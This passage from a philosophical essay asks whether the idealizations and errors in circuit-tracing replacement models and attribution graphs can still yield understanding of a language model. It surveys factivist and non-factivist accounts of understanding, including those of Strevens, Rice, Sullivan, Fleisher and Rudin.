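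Páez's claim that access is blocked is less convincing now than when it was made. Páez argues partly from the randomness of training, but that randomness affects how a network gets its weights. Once training is over, the weights and the prompt determine the probabilities of the next token, apart from tiny rounding effects. Páez also says that nobody can trace a network's successes and failures to particular causal paths in its hidden layers. Circuit tracing attempts this, and researchers have checked some of the paths by intervening on the network. Their access is still poor in places, but that doesn't make truth an impossible standard.

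Páez's other reasons don't depend on this claim. A doctor or parole officer who uses an AI system won't become a computer scientist, so the best model of the system depends partly on who needs to understand it. This is a better argument for giving the public simple surrogates than for giving inaccurate ones to the researchers who read attribution graphs.

Páez also does not think a surrogate is adequate just because it is useful. A purely functional understanding, of what a system does and what it is for, falls well short of what people want from explainable AI.

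### Conditions for a replacement model

Applied to circuit tracing, these accounts would require different things of a replacement model:

| Account | What the replacement model would have to do |
|---|---|
| Elgin | Exemplify a feature that the original network shares, such as a step from "Dallas" to "Texas", as part of an account that answers to evidence about the network |
| De Regt | Let researchers see roughly how the network will behave without exact calculation, while fitting the observations and being consistent |
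| De Regt and Gijsbers | Lead to correct predictions about the network, practical applications and fruitful research |
| Potochnik | Reveal a causal pattern that the network embodies and that bears on the researcher's question |
| Páez | Give its intended users access to facts about how the network works, beyond what it does |

De Regt and Gijsbers require correct predictions, but they don't rule out a model that predicts the network's next token and fails to predict what happens when researchers switch off an internal step. Potochnik's condition varies with the question. If a researcher wants to know how the network's answers depend on the words in the prompt, a pattern that links prompts to answers may be enough, whatever happens in between. If she wants to know whether the network reached "Austin" by way of "Texas", the pattern has to include that step, and the network itself has to take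 it.

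## How do philosophers who require truth account for idealized models?

Carter and Gordon note that most high-school students have some understanding of Ptolemy's astronomy, even though it is false. But understanding the theory is different from understanding the planets. An astronomer who gave up Ptolemy for Copernicus would naturally say "I thought I understood why the planets sometimes move backwards", not "I used to understand it". Factivists take such remarks at face value. They hold that someone who grasps a coherent but false explanation only thinks she understands the phenomenon.

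Michael Strevens, quoted in *Understanding Realism* (Rice 2021), holds a strict version of the requirement, on which a person has scientific understanding of a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a correct scientific explanation of it. Kareem Khalifa requires slightly less. According to *Towards Ideal Understanding* (Hubert and Malfatti 2023), he grants a person minimal understanding if she believes an explanation that is approximately true and cites something that made a difference to the outcome.

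Idealized models are a problem for factivists, who hold that understanding requires truth, because physicists seem to understand gases through a model of particles that no gas contains. Some factivists answer that the model is true in the respects that matter, or true when interpreted properly. Others apply the truth requirement to the beliefs people form by using the model.

### Marking what makes no difference

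Strevens thinks an explanation should include only the factors that made a difference. *The Truth About Better Understanding?* (Ross 2021) discusses an example in which a baseball breaks a window while the players shout. The ball and the shouts both set the glass vibrating, but the window would have broken without the shouts, so the explanation should leave them out.

Strevens thinks idealizations mark irrelevant factors. On his view, when physicists set the forces between gas molecules to zero, they are claiming that these forces make no difference to how pressure rises as volume falls, which is true at low density. He prefers the idealized explanation to a fully accurate one because it shows people which factors they can ignore. Elgin praises the ideal gas law for a similar reason, but Strevens thinks that what people grasp through it is true.

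This works only if the distorted factors really make no difference. The Hardy-Weinberg model in genetics is a hard case. Suppose that a gene has two versions, $A_1$ and $A_2$, which make up proportions $p$ and $q$ of all the copies in a population. If the organisms mate at random, the next generation will have the genotypes $A_1A_1$, $A_1A_2$ and $A_2A_2$ in the proportions

$$p^2, \quad 2pq, \quad q^2$$

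With $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.4$, these are 36%, 48% and 16%. The share of $A_1$ is then $0.36 + 0.48/2 = 0.6$, the same as before, so the proportions stay constant from then on.

The model assumes an infinite population, which removes drift, the random change in a gene's frequency from one generation to the next. In a real population of 50, drift typically moves the share of $A_1$ by about 0.05 in a single generation. Rice (2019), in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, points out that drift makes a difference in every real population, and that the model also leaves out selection, mutation and migration. If biologists took each omission as a claim that the omitted factor is irrelevant, most of those claims would be false.

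Strevens could reply that drift is irrelevant to the narrower fact that inheritance alone doesn't use up variation. That seems right, but then the model doesn't explain why a particular population has the gene frequencies it has.

### Reading a model with a key

Roman Frigg and James Nguyen think idealized models are false only if people read them literally. Nobody calls a map false for showing Chicago and London 40 centimetres apart. If the scale is one millimetre to ten miles, the reader converts the distance to 4,000 miles, which is roughly correct.

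They argue that scientific models work in the same way. A model stands for a target and displays certain features, which a key converts into the features the user attributes to the target. The key for the Hardy-Weinberg model turns "infinite" into "large enough for drift to be negligible". The converted claim is true of a population of a million, where drift typically moves the share of $A_1$ by only about 0.0003 per generation, but false of a population of 50.

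Their account covers more kinds of distortion than Strevens's. For example, engineers drag a small model of a ship through a tank to find out how much resistance the full-sized ship will meet. They can't just multiply the result by the ratio of the lengths, because the water's viscosity affects small objects disproportionately. The key that converts the model's resistance into the ship's is a complicated formula, and working it out takes a thorough study of how ships and models behave.

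The ship example also shows a weakness of this account: a model may yield truths only because people put a lot of knowledge into the key. If they could choose the key after seeing the facts, they could make any model come out true. People therefore have to settle the key in advance and need some reason to trust it. Frigg and Nguyen say that keys in science are usually implicit and that students learn them through practice. This is more reassuring for mechanics, which has had centuries to settle its conventions, than for attribution graphs, which date from 2025.

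### Does the falsehood do any of the work?

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, ask whether the falsehood in an idealized model contributes anything to understanding. They think it contributes only convenience, by making calculations easier or important features more noticeable. They test this in three steps:

1. Show that the idealization is convenient.
2. Show that people could reach the same insight from a more accurate model, with more effort.
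3. Show that the idealized model gives this insight only where it approximates the more accurate one.

The ideal gas model passes the test. The extra terms of the virial equation shrink towards zero as the volume grows, so physicists can learn from the accurate equation that the forces between molecules stop mattering. If those terms had not shrunk, the model would have wrongly treated the forces as irrelevant.

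They also discuss Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two types of agent live on a checkerboard. An agent moves to the nearest free square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own type. The board ends up segregated, even though none of the agents wanted that. The model ignores the cost of moving and the laws that kept people apart in cities such as Baltimore. Later researchers added preferences taken from surveys and confirmed that such preferences can contribute to segregation. If they had found instead that racist institutions and racial prejudice caused all of the segregation, Schelling's model would be just as elegant, but it would not have identified an actual cause.

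Sullivan and Khalifa distinguish understanding a phenomenon from finding a model "legible", or easy to follow, since many crackpot theories are legible. This is their reply to the objection that people plainly understand more with the simple model. They accept that scientists can't understand anything through a model they find illegible, but deny that this gives the falsehoods in a legible model any value as knowledge. They imagine people who can see that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only if they picture the gas particles as a community that has banished Einstein. The picture helps these people reach a truth, but it would be odd to say that the picture itself provides any insight into gases. An attribution graph with English labels is more legible than a table of weights, but on this view that alone doesn't count towards understanding the network.

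The second step is the most open to doubt. *How Narratives Can Deidealize Models* reports the criticism that scientists usually can't relax a model's assumptions one at a time. But Sullivan and Khalifa need only a more accurate way to reach the same insight, which might be a quite different model. A language model's weights are already a perfectly accurate description of it, but nobody knows how to get from the weights alone to a readable account of how the model handles the Dallas prompt. Sullivan and Khalifa also present their argument as shifting the burden of proof, and leave open whether someone will find a case where a falsehood does more.

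### Tolerating some falsehood

Quasi-factivists allow understanding to include some falsehoods. Kvanvig's version allows them only on peripheral matters, which handles an expert's minor mistakes well, but idealizations are harder to treat as peripheral. The Hardy-Weinberg proportions, for instance, hold exactly because the model assumes an infinite population. Rice adds that scientists rarely believe their idealizations, so it is unclear why these should count among their beliefs about the subject.

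Another version relies on a judgement about the model. John Greco points out that people will say someone knows it is 3 o'clock when it is 3:01, because "3 o'clock" is true enough. Taylor (2023), in *Afactivism about understanding cognition*, describes how this applies to scientific explanations. If an explanation $p$ is strictly false, a person can still judge that $p$ is true enough. On this version, the person gains understanding from that judgement, $p^*$, which is true, and not from $p$ itself.

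However, $p^*$ may contain very little information. If an expert tells a visitor that the Dallas graph is true enough, the visitor may accept a true sentence but learn almost nothing about the network. She needs to know in which respects the graph is nearly right and for which questions. Ross also doubts that closeness to the truth covers every useful idealization, since no finite population is approximately infinite. Snell's law of refraction, another common example, holds in fewer than half of cases.

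### Explaining better and worse understanding

Ross defends strict factivism against an argument from Elgin about education. A child who learns that humans descended from apes understands evolution better than one who thinks they descended from butterflies. Elgin regards the belief about apes as strictly false, because humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that wasn't an ape. A falsehood therefore seems to have improved the child's understanding.

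Ross replies that the child also picks up true beliefs, for example that humans have non-human ancestors and that the change was gradual. Suppose two children both believe the claim about apes, but one thinks the change was gradual and the other thinks it happened overnight. The first child understands evolution better, though they share the false belief. Now suppose two children share all the relevant true beliefs, and only one is told about the apes. If she infers nothing new from it, she doesn't seem to understand evolution any better than the other child. Ross concludes that false beliefs can lead people to understanding but are never part of it.

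Ross argues that someone can learn from an idealized model even if she overlooks its simplifications. For example, crows on an island in British Columbia open whelks by dropping them onto rocks from about five metres. A biologist's model shows that this height strikes a good balance between the energy spent on flying and the chance of breaking the shell. The model treats all flight as horizontal and gives every crow the same metabolic rate, but according to Ross, someone who misses this can still learn from it why five metres is a good height. Greco disagrees, and holds that a scientist who doesn't realise a model is idealized understands only the model. If Ross is right, a reader who takes an attribution graph too literally could still learn something about the network, provided some of what she comes to believe is true.

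Taylor objects that this requires people to agree on which parts of an explanation are idealized. If they can't agree whether "all crow flight is horizontal" is a simplification or a claim about crows, they can't say what a reader of the model has understood. Taylor thinks cognitive science is in this position, and proposes that, for now, the truth of its explanations is irrelevant to whether they give understanding. This seems too strong, because whether crows fly horizontally doesn't depend on what researchers agree about. A reader's belief can therefore be true even if nobody is sure it is. But the objection shows that people may be unable to tell how much they understand.

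Ross's account has two further gaps. First, the beliefs that readers supposedly recover are true "at least as generalisations or approximations", but Ross criticises others for relying on approximate truth. Second, Ross leaves open whether adding a false belief can make someone's understanding worse. If a person learns from a graph that the network goes through Texas but also picks up several false beliefs about how it gets there, Ross's account credits her with the true belief but doesn't settle whether the false ones count against her.

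### When the distortion is everywhere

Several of these proposals try to separate what is true in a model from what is false. Rice calls this the decompositional strategy and argues that it rests on three assumptions:

- **Target decomposition.** The real system divides into factors that matter to the phenomenon and factors that don't.
- **Model decomposition.** The model divides into accurate and inaccurate parts, whose contributions people can tell apart.
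- **Mapping.** The accurate parts correspond to the factors that matter, and the inaccurate parts distort only the factors that don't.

Rice argues against two of the three assumptions and sets aside the one about the target. The Hardy-Weinberg model is a counterexample to the mapping assumption because it distorts factors that matter in every real population.

The case against model decomposition starts from how scientists use mathematics. To work out how fast the molecules of a gas move, physicists assume that they move at random, don't interact and have statistically independent velocities. These assumptions let them apply the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve. Without the assumptions, the theorem no longer applies. So one can't delete the false assumptions and keep an accurate remainder, because whatever is accurate in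 the result was derived with their help. R. A. Fisher borrowed this approach from gas theory to found population genetics, which brought the assumption of an infinite population into biology.

In statistical mechanics, the equations for a finite number of particles describe only smooth changes, so they can't represent the abrupt change people observe in a phase transition such as boiling. Physicists represent the abrupt change by letting the number of particles go to infinity, although real systems have a finite number. Rice concludes that many of the best scientific models are "holistically distorted", meaning that their false assumptions affect almost everything in them.

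If Rice is right, we can't keep the true part of such a model and discard the rest. This is a serious problem for Strevens, who needs the accurate part to explain on its own, and for anyone who hopes to confine a model's falsehoods to its peripheral parts. It also threatens the third step of Sullivan and Khalifa's test, which credits only the parts that approximate a more accurate model. It is less of a problem for Ross, who sorts a reader's beliefs into true and false and doesn't need to sort the parts of the model. Frigg and Nguyen can probably adapt too, since a key could apply to the results of the whole model.

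Rice is nevertheless a factivist. *Factive Scientific Understanding Without Accurate Representation* (Rice, 2016) had already argued that a model can give factive understanding without accurately representing the factors that make a difference. According to *Understanding Realism*, a person understands a phenomenon if she grasps correct information about how it would or wouldn't change if features of the system were different, and can fit this information into a larger body of mostly true beliefs. The model is only a means of getting the information. For example, Darwin's followers worried that inheritance would blend parents' traits and so destroy the variation that natural selection needs. The Hardy-Weinberg model, which assumes an infinite population, showed that variation can persist under Mendel's laws. Biologists can grasp this truth about what is possible without believing that real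 populations are infinite.

This leaves open why conclusions from a badly distorted model should hold for a real system. Rice's main answer is universality, the fact that systems made of very different things can show the same large-scale behaviour. Fluids and magnets behave alike near their critical points, and species with very different forms of inheritance end up with equal numbers of males and females. If a model and its target belong to the same universality class, the answers scientists get from the model to what-if questions can also be true of the target, even if for quite different reasons. Scientists don't need to explain why the class exists, but they need evidence that the target belongs to it.

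Rice's case against decomposition is strong, though it may prove less about gases than Rice suggests. Physicists can't remove the idealizations from the derivation, but they can compare the resulting law with the virial equation and find where it is nearly right. Separating a model's true results from its false ones is easier than separating its true parts from its false ones, as long as there is something more accurate to compare the results with.

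### A transcoder learns its features together

Rice's argument applies to transcoders, even though they aren't built from assumptions like a physicist's model of a gas, because training adjusts all the features at once and the accuracy term in the loss measures only the error in their sum. Suppose two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to an MLP's output, and two transcoder features contribute 5 and −1. Both pairs add up to 4, so the error is zero, but neither feature matches either neuron. If a researcher discards the −1 as an artefact, the remaining feature gives 5 instead of 4. Similarly, in the Boolean network, four of the transcoder's eight features cancelled intermediate values that didn't apply.

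Error nodes separate what the transcoder reconstructed from what it missed, but each one holds only what the features missed in total, so they don't solve this problem. In the example, the error node would hold nothing, although both features are wrong. A factivist therefore can't get a true explanation by ignoring the error nodes and believing the rest of the graph.

Researchers may well be able to sort features, to some extent, by whether they have counterparts in the network. The features' contributions are additive, so a researcher can calculate exactly what each one does in the local replacement model and then look for its counterpart. Shabalin and Piotrowski's work on Gemma suggests that some features have much clearer counterparts than others. But training doesn't sort the features this way, and the graph doesn't show which ones have counterparts.

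Universality is of limited help here. The Boolean network and the transcoder's lookup table always give the same answer, so they belong to the same class in that respect. By Rice's standard, a person could use the lookup table to gain true understanding of how the answer depends on $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, but she would still be wrong about the intermediate steps. Rice allows a model and its target to behave alike for different reasons, but researchers who trace circuits usually want to know those reasons.

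### What interpretability researchers are looking for

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include this aim in their definition of the field. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level (about the network itself), ontic (describing what is really there), causal-mechanistic (tracing causes step by step) and falsifiable. They also follow Strevens and Khalifa in holding that people understand a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it.

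They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps match as well. Their formal definition compares activations. If $s_i$ are the activations that the explanation gives for layer $i$, and $x_i$ are the network's own, the explanation is faithful to the extent that

$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{at every layer } i$$

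for inputs from some chosen distribution.

This definition is weaker than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's aim. The Boolean transcoder satisfies it while getting the mechanism wrong, and any local replacement model satisfies it on its own prompt because of the error terms. To meet their aim, the definition would also have to cover how the activations depend on one another.

They also argue that a network has a unique "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of incompatible explanations for an XOR network, so it is doubtful that researchers could always identify this account, even if it exists.

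### What each view asks of a replacement model

Applied to the Dallas prompt, the views set these conditions:

| View | What has to be true for a person to understand the network's answer |
|---|---|
| Strevens | The graph is right about every step that made a difference to "Austin" and distorts only what made none |
| Frigg and Nguyen | Researchers have a reliable key for turning nodes and arrows into claims about the network, and the resulting claims are true |
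| Sullivan and Khalifa | Her insight comes from respects in which the graph approximates an accurate account; its falsehoods only make it easier to use |
| Kvanvig | The falsehoods she believes concern minor details, not central steps such as the one through "Texas" |
| Greco | She judges, correctly, that the graph is true enough for her question |
| Ross | She comes to hold true beliefs about how the network reached "Austin", and she understands only as much as they cover |
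| Rice | She learns correctly how the answer would change if features of the network were different, and most of her other beliefs about its answer are true |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | The steps in her explanation match the network's own mechanism, as well as its output |

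## Are the errors of a replacement model idealizations?

Computer scientists were explaining opaque AI systems with simpler substitutes long before circuit tracing, and critics objected that a substitute can't explain a system it doesn't match. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that "explanations must be wrong." If an explanation were completely faithful to a model, she argues, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. So an explanation simple enough to be useful must differ from the model somewhere.

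### Right predictions, wrong reasons

An explanation that agrees with the original model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and Rudin thinks people can't trust it if they can't tell which cases those are. She thinks it is a bigger problem when a surrogate matches the original model's predictions but uses different information. US courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a surrogate that uses race could match COMPAS closely even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

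Her remedy is to use models that people can read directly. For example, three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS does. Nobody has a comparably simple substitute for a language model, so her remedy doesn't help someone who wants to understand Claude 3.5 Haiku.

An explanation can leave things out without containing anything false, so the claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong. "The network went through Texas" omits almost everything about Claude 3.5 Haiku and may still be true. Rudin's argument works better against a surrogate that gives an output for every input, as the full replacement model does. That model picks the same top token as the network on only half of the test prompts, far short of the 90% that Rudin considers inadequate. The local replacement model, which the graphs describe, avoids this complaint because its error terms guarantee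 that it matches the network on its own prompt. The complaint about COMPAS still applies to it, because a model can match the network's outputs and still mislead people about how the network produced them, as the Boolean network's transcoder would have done despite matching every answer.

### Models of models

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this line of criticism the rationalization objection, because it treats surrogate explanations like the plausible reasons people invent for an action after the fact. He sets it out as an argument:

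1. The explanation is a model that doesn't compute the same function as the original.
2. It represents the original imperfectly.
3. If an explanation has both defects, it probably doesn't give people a significant degree of understanding.
4. So these explanations don't give people a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. The ideal gas law has both defects as an account of real gases, but people still learn a good deal about gases from it. He thinks a surrogate represents an AI system, which is itself a model, in the same way that the gas law represents a gas.

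His main example is LIME, a method for explaining a single decision by a classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by greying out parts of a photograph, and records how the classifier labels each one. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies most like the original. In one case, LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The linear model represents the classifier as adding up a weighted list of features, although the classifier doesn't work that way.

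Fleisher looks for signs that a falsehood in a model is an idealization rather than a mistake. The falsehood should make the model simple enough to grasp, show which factors make no difference (as when physicists set the forces between gas molecules to zero), and help people focus on one causal pattern by suppressing others. He adds that the distortion should be deliberate and that the model should have the usual marks of success, such as good predictions. None of these signs is conclusive, and he concedes that anyone can write down a simple model that is obviously false.

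Flagging and focusing can conflict, however. LIME greys out a region of a photograph if it makes no difference to the classification. It may also grey out a region that would matter if it changed a lot, because LIME gives little weight to large changes. Fleisher defends this by arguing that people usually want to know about small changes. A loan applicant, for example, wants to hear that a slightly higher income would help. But someone looking at the picture can't tell whether a region is grey because it makes no difference or because only a large change to it would matter.

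One might still wonder whether the surrogate is right. Fleisher replies that scientists face the same question about every model and settle it by testing predictions and weighing theoretical virtues. He claims only that there is no objection in principle, and he admits that many current methods would do badly, since they often disagree about which features mattered and some are easy to fool.

This defence applies less well to attribution graphs than to LIME. Fleisher has in mind people who want to know which facts led to a decision and how they might get a different one. He thinks the workings of a network's individual units are irrelevant to them. Researchers who trace circuits, however, are asking about the network's internal workings. LIME also has the advantage of fitting its line to how the system responds to changes in its input. If it sampled the function $x^2$ at 1.9, 2 and 2.1, its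 line would have a slope of 4, which is correct at 2. The local replacement model in the earlier example had a slope of 3.

### Sullivan's tests

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone is not a defect. She thinks Fleisher has shown that methods like LIME are meant to idealize, but she asks whether they succeed. Her cautionary example is a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms spread much farther. As a result, the model overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later removed the limit. The distortion was deliberate and simplified the model, so it had two of the features Fleisher looks for in an idealization.

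Sullivan's framework takes a method through four stages. Researchers state what the explanation is for, identify the kind of idealization it uses and what justifies that kind, choose tests that match the aim, and check what users take away from the result. An idealization fails if it falls short at any stage or if the stages don't fit together. As a working hypothesis, she assumes that the methods aim at what Strevens describes, where a model distorts only factors that make no difference. She proposes three tests:

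| Test | Condition |
|---|---|
| Map | $b(x) = e(x)$ for every input $x$ |
| Elimination | $b(X - Y) = b(X)$ for every $Y \subset I_e$ |
| Prob | $P(\text{rule}(x)) > t$ for every $x$ |

Here $b$ is the original system and $e$ is the explanation. The map test requires them to give the same output for every input. In the elimination test, $X$ is the full set of input features and $I_e$ is the subset that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing any feature in $I_e$ from the input should not change the original system's decision. The prob test loosens either of the other tests by requiring only that it hold with a probability above a threshold $t$.

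LIME and its best-known alternative, SHAP, fail the map test. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method agreed with the original system only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Both LIME and SHAP can pass the looser version of the test if the threshold is low enough, but she doubts that even a threshold of 0.8 would support a causal claim. She knew of no experiment that ran the elimination test, but other researchers have manipulated both methods so that they hide the feature that mattered most, which suggests that neither would pass it reliably.

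Sullivan also examines counterfactual explanations, which tell people what small change would have reversed a decision. These often fail because they are meant both to explain the decision and to advise the person affected. If race was the main reason for a refusal, useful advice has to leave it out because the applicant can't change it, but then the advice no longer explains the refusal. She concludes that idealization failure is common among the leading methods, at least if they are meant to provide Strevens's kind of idealization.

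Her map test is of little use for circuit tracing. The full replacement model fails it, while the local one passes on its own prompt because of its error terms. The Boolean network's transcoder passes on all 16 inputs despite having the wrong mechanism. Elimination works better, but only if researchers apply it to the network's internal states as well as its inputs. If they apply it only to the inputs, the lookup account passes easily, because all four inputs matter and the account treats none of them as irrelevant. The account fails when they apply it to internal states, because it treats the intermediate value $e$ as irrelevant to the final answer, and removing $e$ can change that answer.

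An account can also pass the elimination test while leaving out a working cause. Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku can get from "Dallas" to "Austin" either through "Texas" or by the direct shortcut, and that each route is enough alone. An account that mentions only one route passes, because the network still answers "Austin" when the other is removed. Passing shows only that the network could answer this prompt without the omitted part, which may still have contributed to the answer.

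### Distortions to remove and distortions to keep

In *Three Kinds of Idealization*, Weisberg (2007) describes idealization as the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories, and sorts idealizations by what scientists use them for. Galilean idealizations make a problem easier to handle, and scientists expect to remove them when their methods improve. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* reports Ernan McMullin's view that this kind is acceptable as long as scientists could, in principle, replace it as science progresses. Minimalist idealizations isolate the few causes that matter most. Scientists have no reason to remove these idealizations, because a fuller model would obscure the main causes with detail. The third kind uses several models at once, each with its own strengths. For example, chemists use two models of chemical bonds that make incompatible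 assumptions.

Circuit tracing contains both Galilean and minimalist distortions. Frozen attention looks Galilean, since it makes the edge weights easy to calculate, and Kamath and colleagues have already found a way to do partly without it. Pruning looks minimalist, because researchers would probably want a version that shows only the main paths even if they had unlimited time to read graphs. The unreconstructed remainder is Galilean in intention, because developers hope to shrink it with better transcoders, but nobody knows whether they can remove it entirely.

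Researchers can also test whether a distortion matters by removing it. If they lower the pruning threshold or split up a supernode and their conclusion still holds, the distortion was probably harmless. Errors that the transcoder learned in training are much harder to test this way, because researchers would have to retrain it, which could change all the other features too. Rice argues that scientific models in general have a similar problem, since people can't remove the false parts and leave the rest unchanged.

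Complete removal may be too strict a requirement. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that philosophers have themselves idealized de-idealization, and that physicists justify their models by looser comparisons with more realistic ones. By that standard, comparing a cross-layer graph with a per-layer graph of the same prompt could count as a partial check. On the MIT License prompt, the two graphs disagreed, but the comparison couldn't show which was right.

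Sullivan likewise suggests using several explanation methods together, as chemists do with their two models. An attack designed to fool LIME, for instance, didn't work on SHAP. But when explanations conflict, someone has to decide how to weigh them. Agreement between two transcoders is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both are trained with a sparsity penalty and could make the same mistake. In Olah's toy example, that penalty was enough to produce a feature with no counterpart in the network.

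### A description or another system

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, uses "idealization" in a narrower sense. An approximation is an inexact description of the target. An idealization is another system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the target. Norton illustrates this with an object that falls from rest through a thin medium. If $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $k$ measures friction, its speed after time $t$ is

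$$v(t) = \frac{g}{k}\left(1 - e^{-kt}\right) = gt - \frac{gkt^2}{2} + \frac{gk^2t^3}{6} - \cdots$$

Early in the fall, $v = gt$ is nearly right. With $g = 9.8$ metres per second squared and $k = 0.1$ per second, it gives 9.8 metres per second after one second, when the true speed is 9.3. After ten seconds it gives 98, but the true speed is only about 62. The claim that the speed is roughly $gt$ is an approximation, whereas an imagined object falling in a vacuum is an idealization, a second object for which $v = gt$ is exactly true.

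One can always turn an idealization into an approximation by dropping the second system and keeping the description, but one cannot always turn an approximation into an idealization. Norton stretches a sphere of radius 1 in one direction into ever longer ellipsoids. The ratio of surface area to volume approaches $3\pi/4$, or about 2.36. If the stretching never stops, the result is an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. So 2.36 is a good approximation for long ellipsoids, but the cylinder is a poor idealization of them.

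The replacement model is a second system, since researchers can run it. The transcoder's individual reconstructions are approximations, and on the 18-layer model they are fairly good, but the complete model built from them often gives a different output from the network. Roughly accurate descriptions of the parts therefore don't guarantee a system that behaves roughly like the whole. The mismatch resembles Norton's failed cases, although it comes from accumulating error and his cases involve limits at infinity.

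It is therefore often safer to use the local replacement model to arrive at a claim about the network, then set the replacement model aside and ask whether the claim is roughly true. For example, the claim might be that "Dallas" features in the network activate something that represents Texas, which then promotes "Austin". A factivist should like this approach because it gives her a definite statement to assess, though it doesn't supply any evidence for that statement.

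How bad an error is also depends on the question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats explanations as surrogates that answer a chosen set of causal queries, and measures the distance between the true answer and the surrogate's:

$$D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)$$

Here $q$ is a query, $\mathfrak{C}$ is the network treated as a causal system, and $S_e$ gives the surrogate's answers. In the $x^2$ example, let $D$ be the absolute difference between the network's answer and the surrogate's. The distance is 0 when the query asks for the MLP's output at $x = 2$ but 2 when it asks what the output would be if $x$ rose to 3, so the same constant error term is harmless for the first query and misleading for the second.

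### The departures one by one

These works suggest four questions about each departure in the earlier inventory. Weisberg and Fleisher would ask whether it is deliberate. Fleisher's flagging and Sullivan's concern for users suggest asking whether readers can see it. Sullivan would also want it tested, and the minimalist standard requires that it not distort what explains the behaviour. Weisberg, Fleisher and Sullivan all wrote before Anthropic introduced circuit tracing, so the answers below apply their criteria to a case they don't discuss. The table also distinguishes two things cross-layer features can do, which are to merge repeated amplification of the same information and to skip a step that the network takes.

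| Departure | Deliberate? | Visible in the graph? | Can researchers test its effect? | Does it touch what explains the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreconstructed remainder | Partly: they accept some error but don't choose what is lost | Yes, its size and effects but not its content | Yes, by removing it | Sometimes, as with the disguised malware request |
| Frozen attention and normalization | Yes | No | Yes, by letting them change or tracing attention too | Often, when attention selects the answer |
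| Merged amplification | Yes | No | Yes, by comparing per-layer graphs and intervening | Usually not |
| Skipped steps | No | No | Yes in toy networks; with difficulty in language models | Yes |
| Inactive features left out | Yes | No | Only for features they already suspect | Sometimes, when suppression matters |
| Pruning | Yes | Only by comparison with a fuller graph | Yes, by changing the threshold | Rarely, if the threshold is sensible |
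| Grouping | Yes | Yes, if readers inspect the members | Yes, by changing members separately | Sometimes |
| Wrong labels | No | No | Yes, on new text | Usually |

An error node is an odd candidate for an idealization. Physicists who set a force to zero represent it as making no difference, whereas an error node shows that something did make a difference, and how much, without identifying what it was. Nothing about this is false on the prompt itself. The assumption that the error stays constant under changes is false, but it is deliberate and documented, and a careful reader knows which nodes it affects and can at least be wary of a graph in which most of the influence runs through them.

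A skipped step comes with no such warning. The researchers chose the sparsity penalty and chose to let features write to later layers, but nobody chose to represent two steps as one. Nobody chooses the weights in a LIME model either, though, and Fleisher still counts its distortions as deliberate. The important difference seems to be what the user knows. Anyone who uses LIME on a neural network knows that the network isn't linear, just as physicists know that molecules aren't points. Someone reading an attribution graph may know that transcoders sometimes learn shortcuts, but she doesn't know which arrows are shortcuts, so this general knowledge doesn't help her set the false ones aside.

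So intention matters less than Weisberg's definition suggests. The limit on nitrogen from roads was deliberate, and it still misled people. A shortcut that nobody intended could become a good idealization once researchers had found it and shown that the missing step didn't affect their question. Until then it is an error, even if it is harmless.

Frozen attention is deliberate but can mislead in a similar way. In the graph for the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has very little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it contributes mainly by affecting attention patterns, which their method doesn't explain. A reader who took the faint connection as a flag, in Strevens's sense, would conclude that "National" hardly matters. The developers can avoid this mistake because they know how they built the graph. LIME's grey regions pose the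 same difficulty, since a low value can mean that something is unimportant or that the method doesn't measure its importance.

A wrong label can pass many tests before anyone notices the error. The feature in the addition study that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 looked at first like a feature for sums ending in 5. Under either label, the feature should be active for 36 + 59, which is 95. Under the wrong label, it should also be active for 32 + 53, which is 85, but it isn't. If the researchers had kept the wrong label, they would have thought that the network had already worked out the last digit in general, when the feature covers only one way of getting it. The wrong label is simpler and makes the graph easier to read, but it oversimplifies what the researchers wanted to find out.

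### What the three views would accept

The next table extends the earlier views to these departures. Its last column follows Elgin and Potochnik, who hold that a false model must get something right about its target.

| Departure | Strict factivist | Quasi-factivist | Non-factivist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreconstructed remainder | Incomplete on the prompt; false about changes | Acceptable if small and away from the main steps | Acceptable if the features still show the pattern of interest |
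| Frozen attention and normalization | Incomplete on the prompt; false about some changes | Acceptable unless attention selects the answer | Useful for asking what happens to information once it has arrived |
| Merged amplification | False about the number of steps | Acceptable, because the error is peripheral | Useful, because it makes the main path easier to see |
| Skipped steps | False | Unacceptable, because the step is central | Unacceptable for questions about the steps |
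| Inactive features left out | Incomplete | Acceptable unless suppression is central | Acceptable unless the question concerns suppression |
| Pruning | Incomplete | Acceptable | Useful, because it isolates the main causes |
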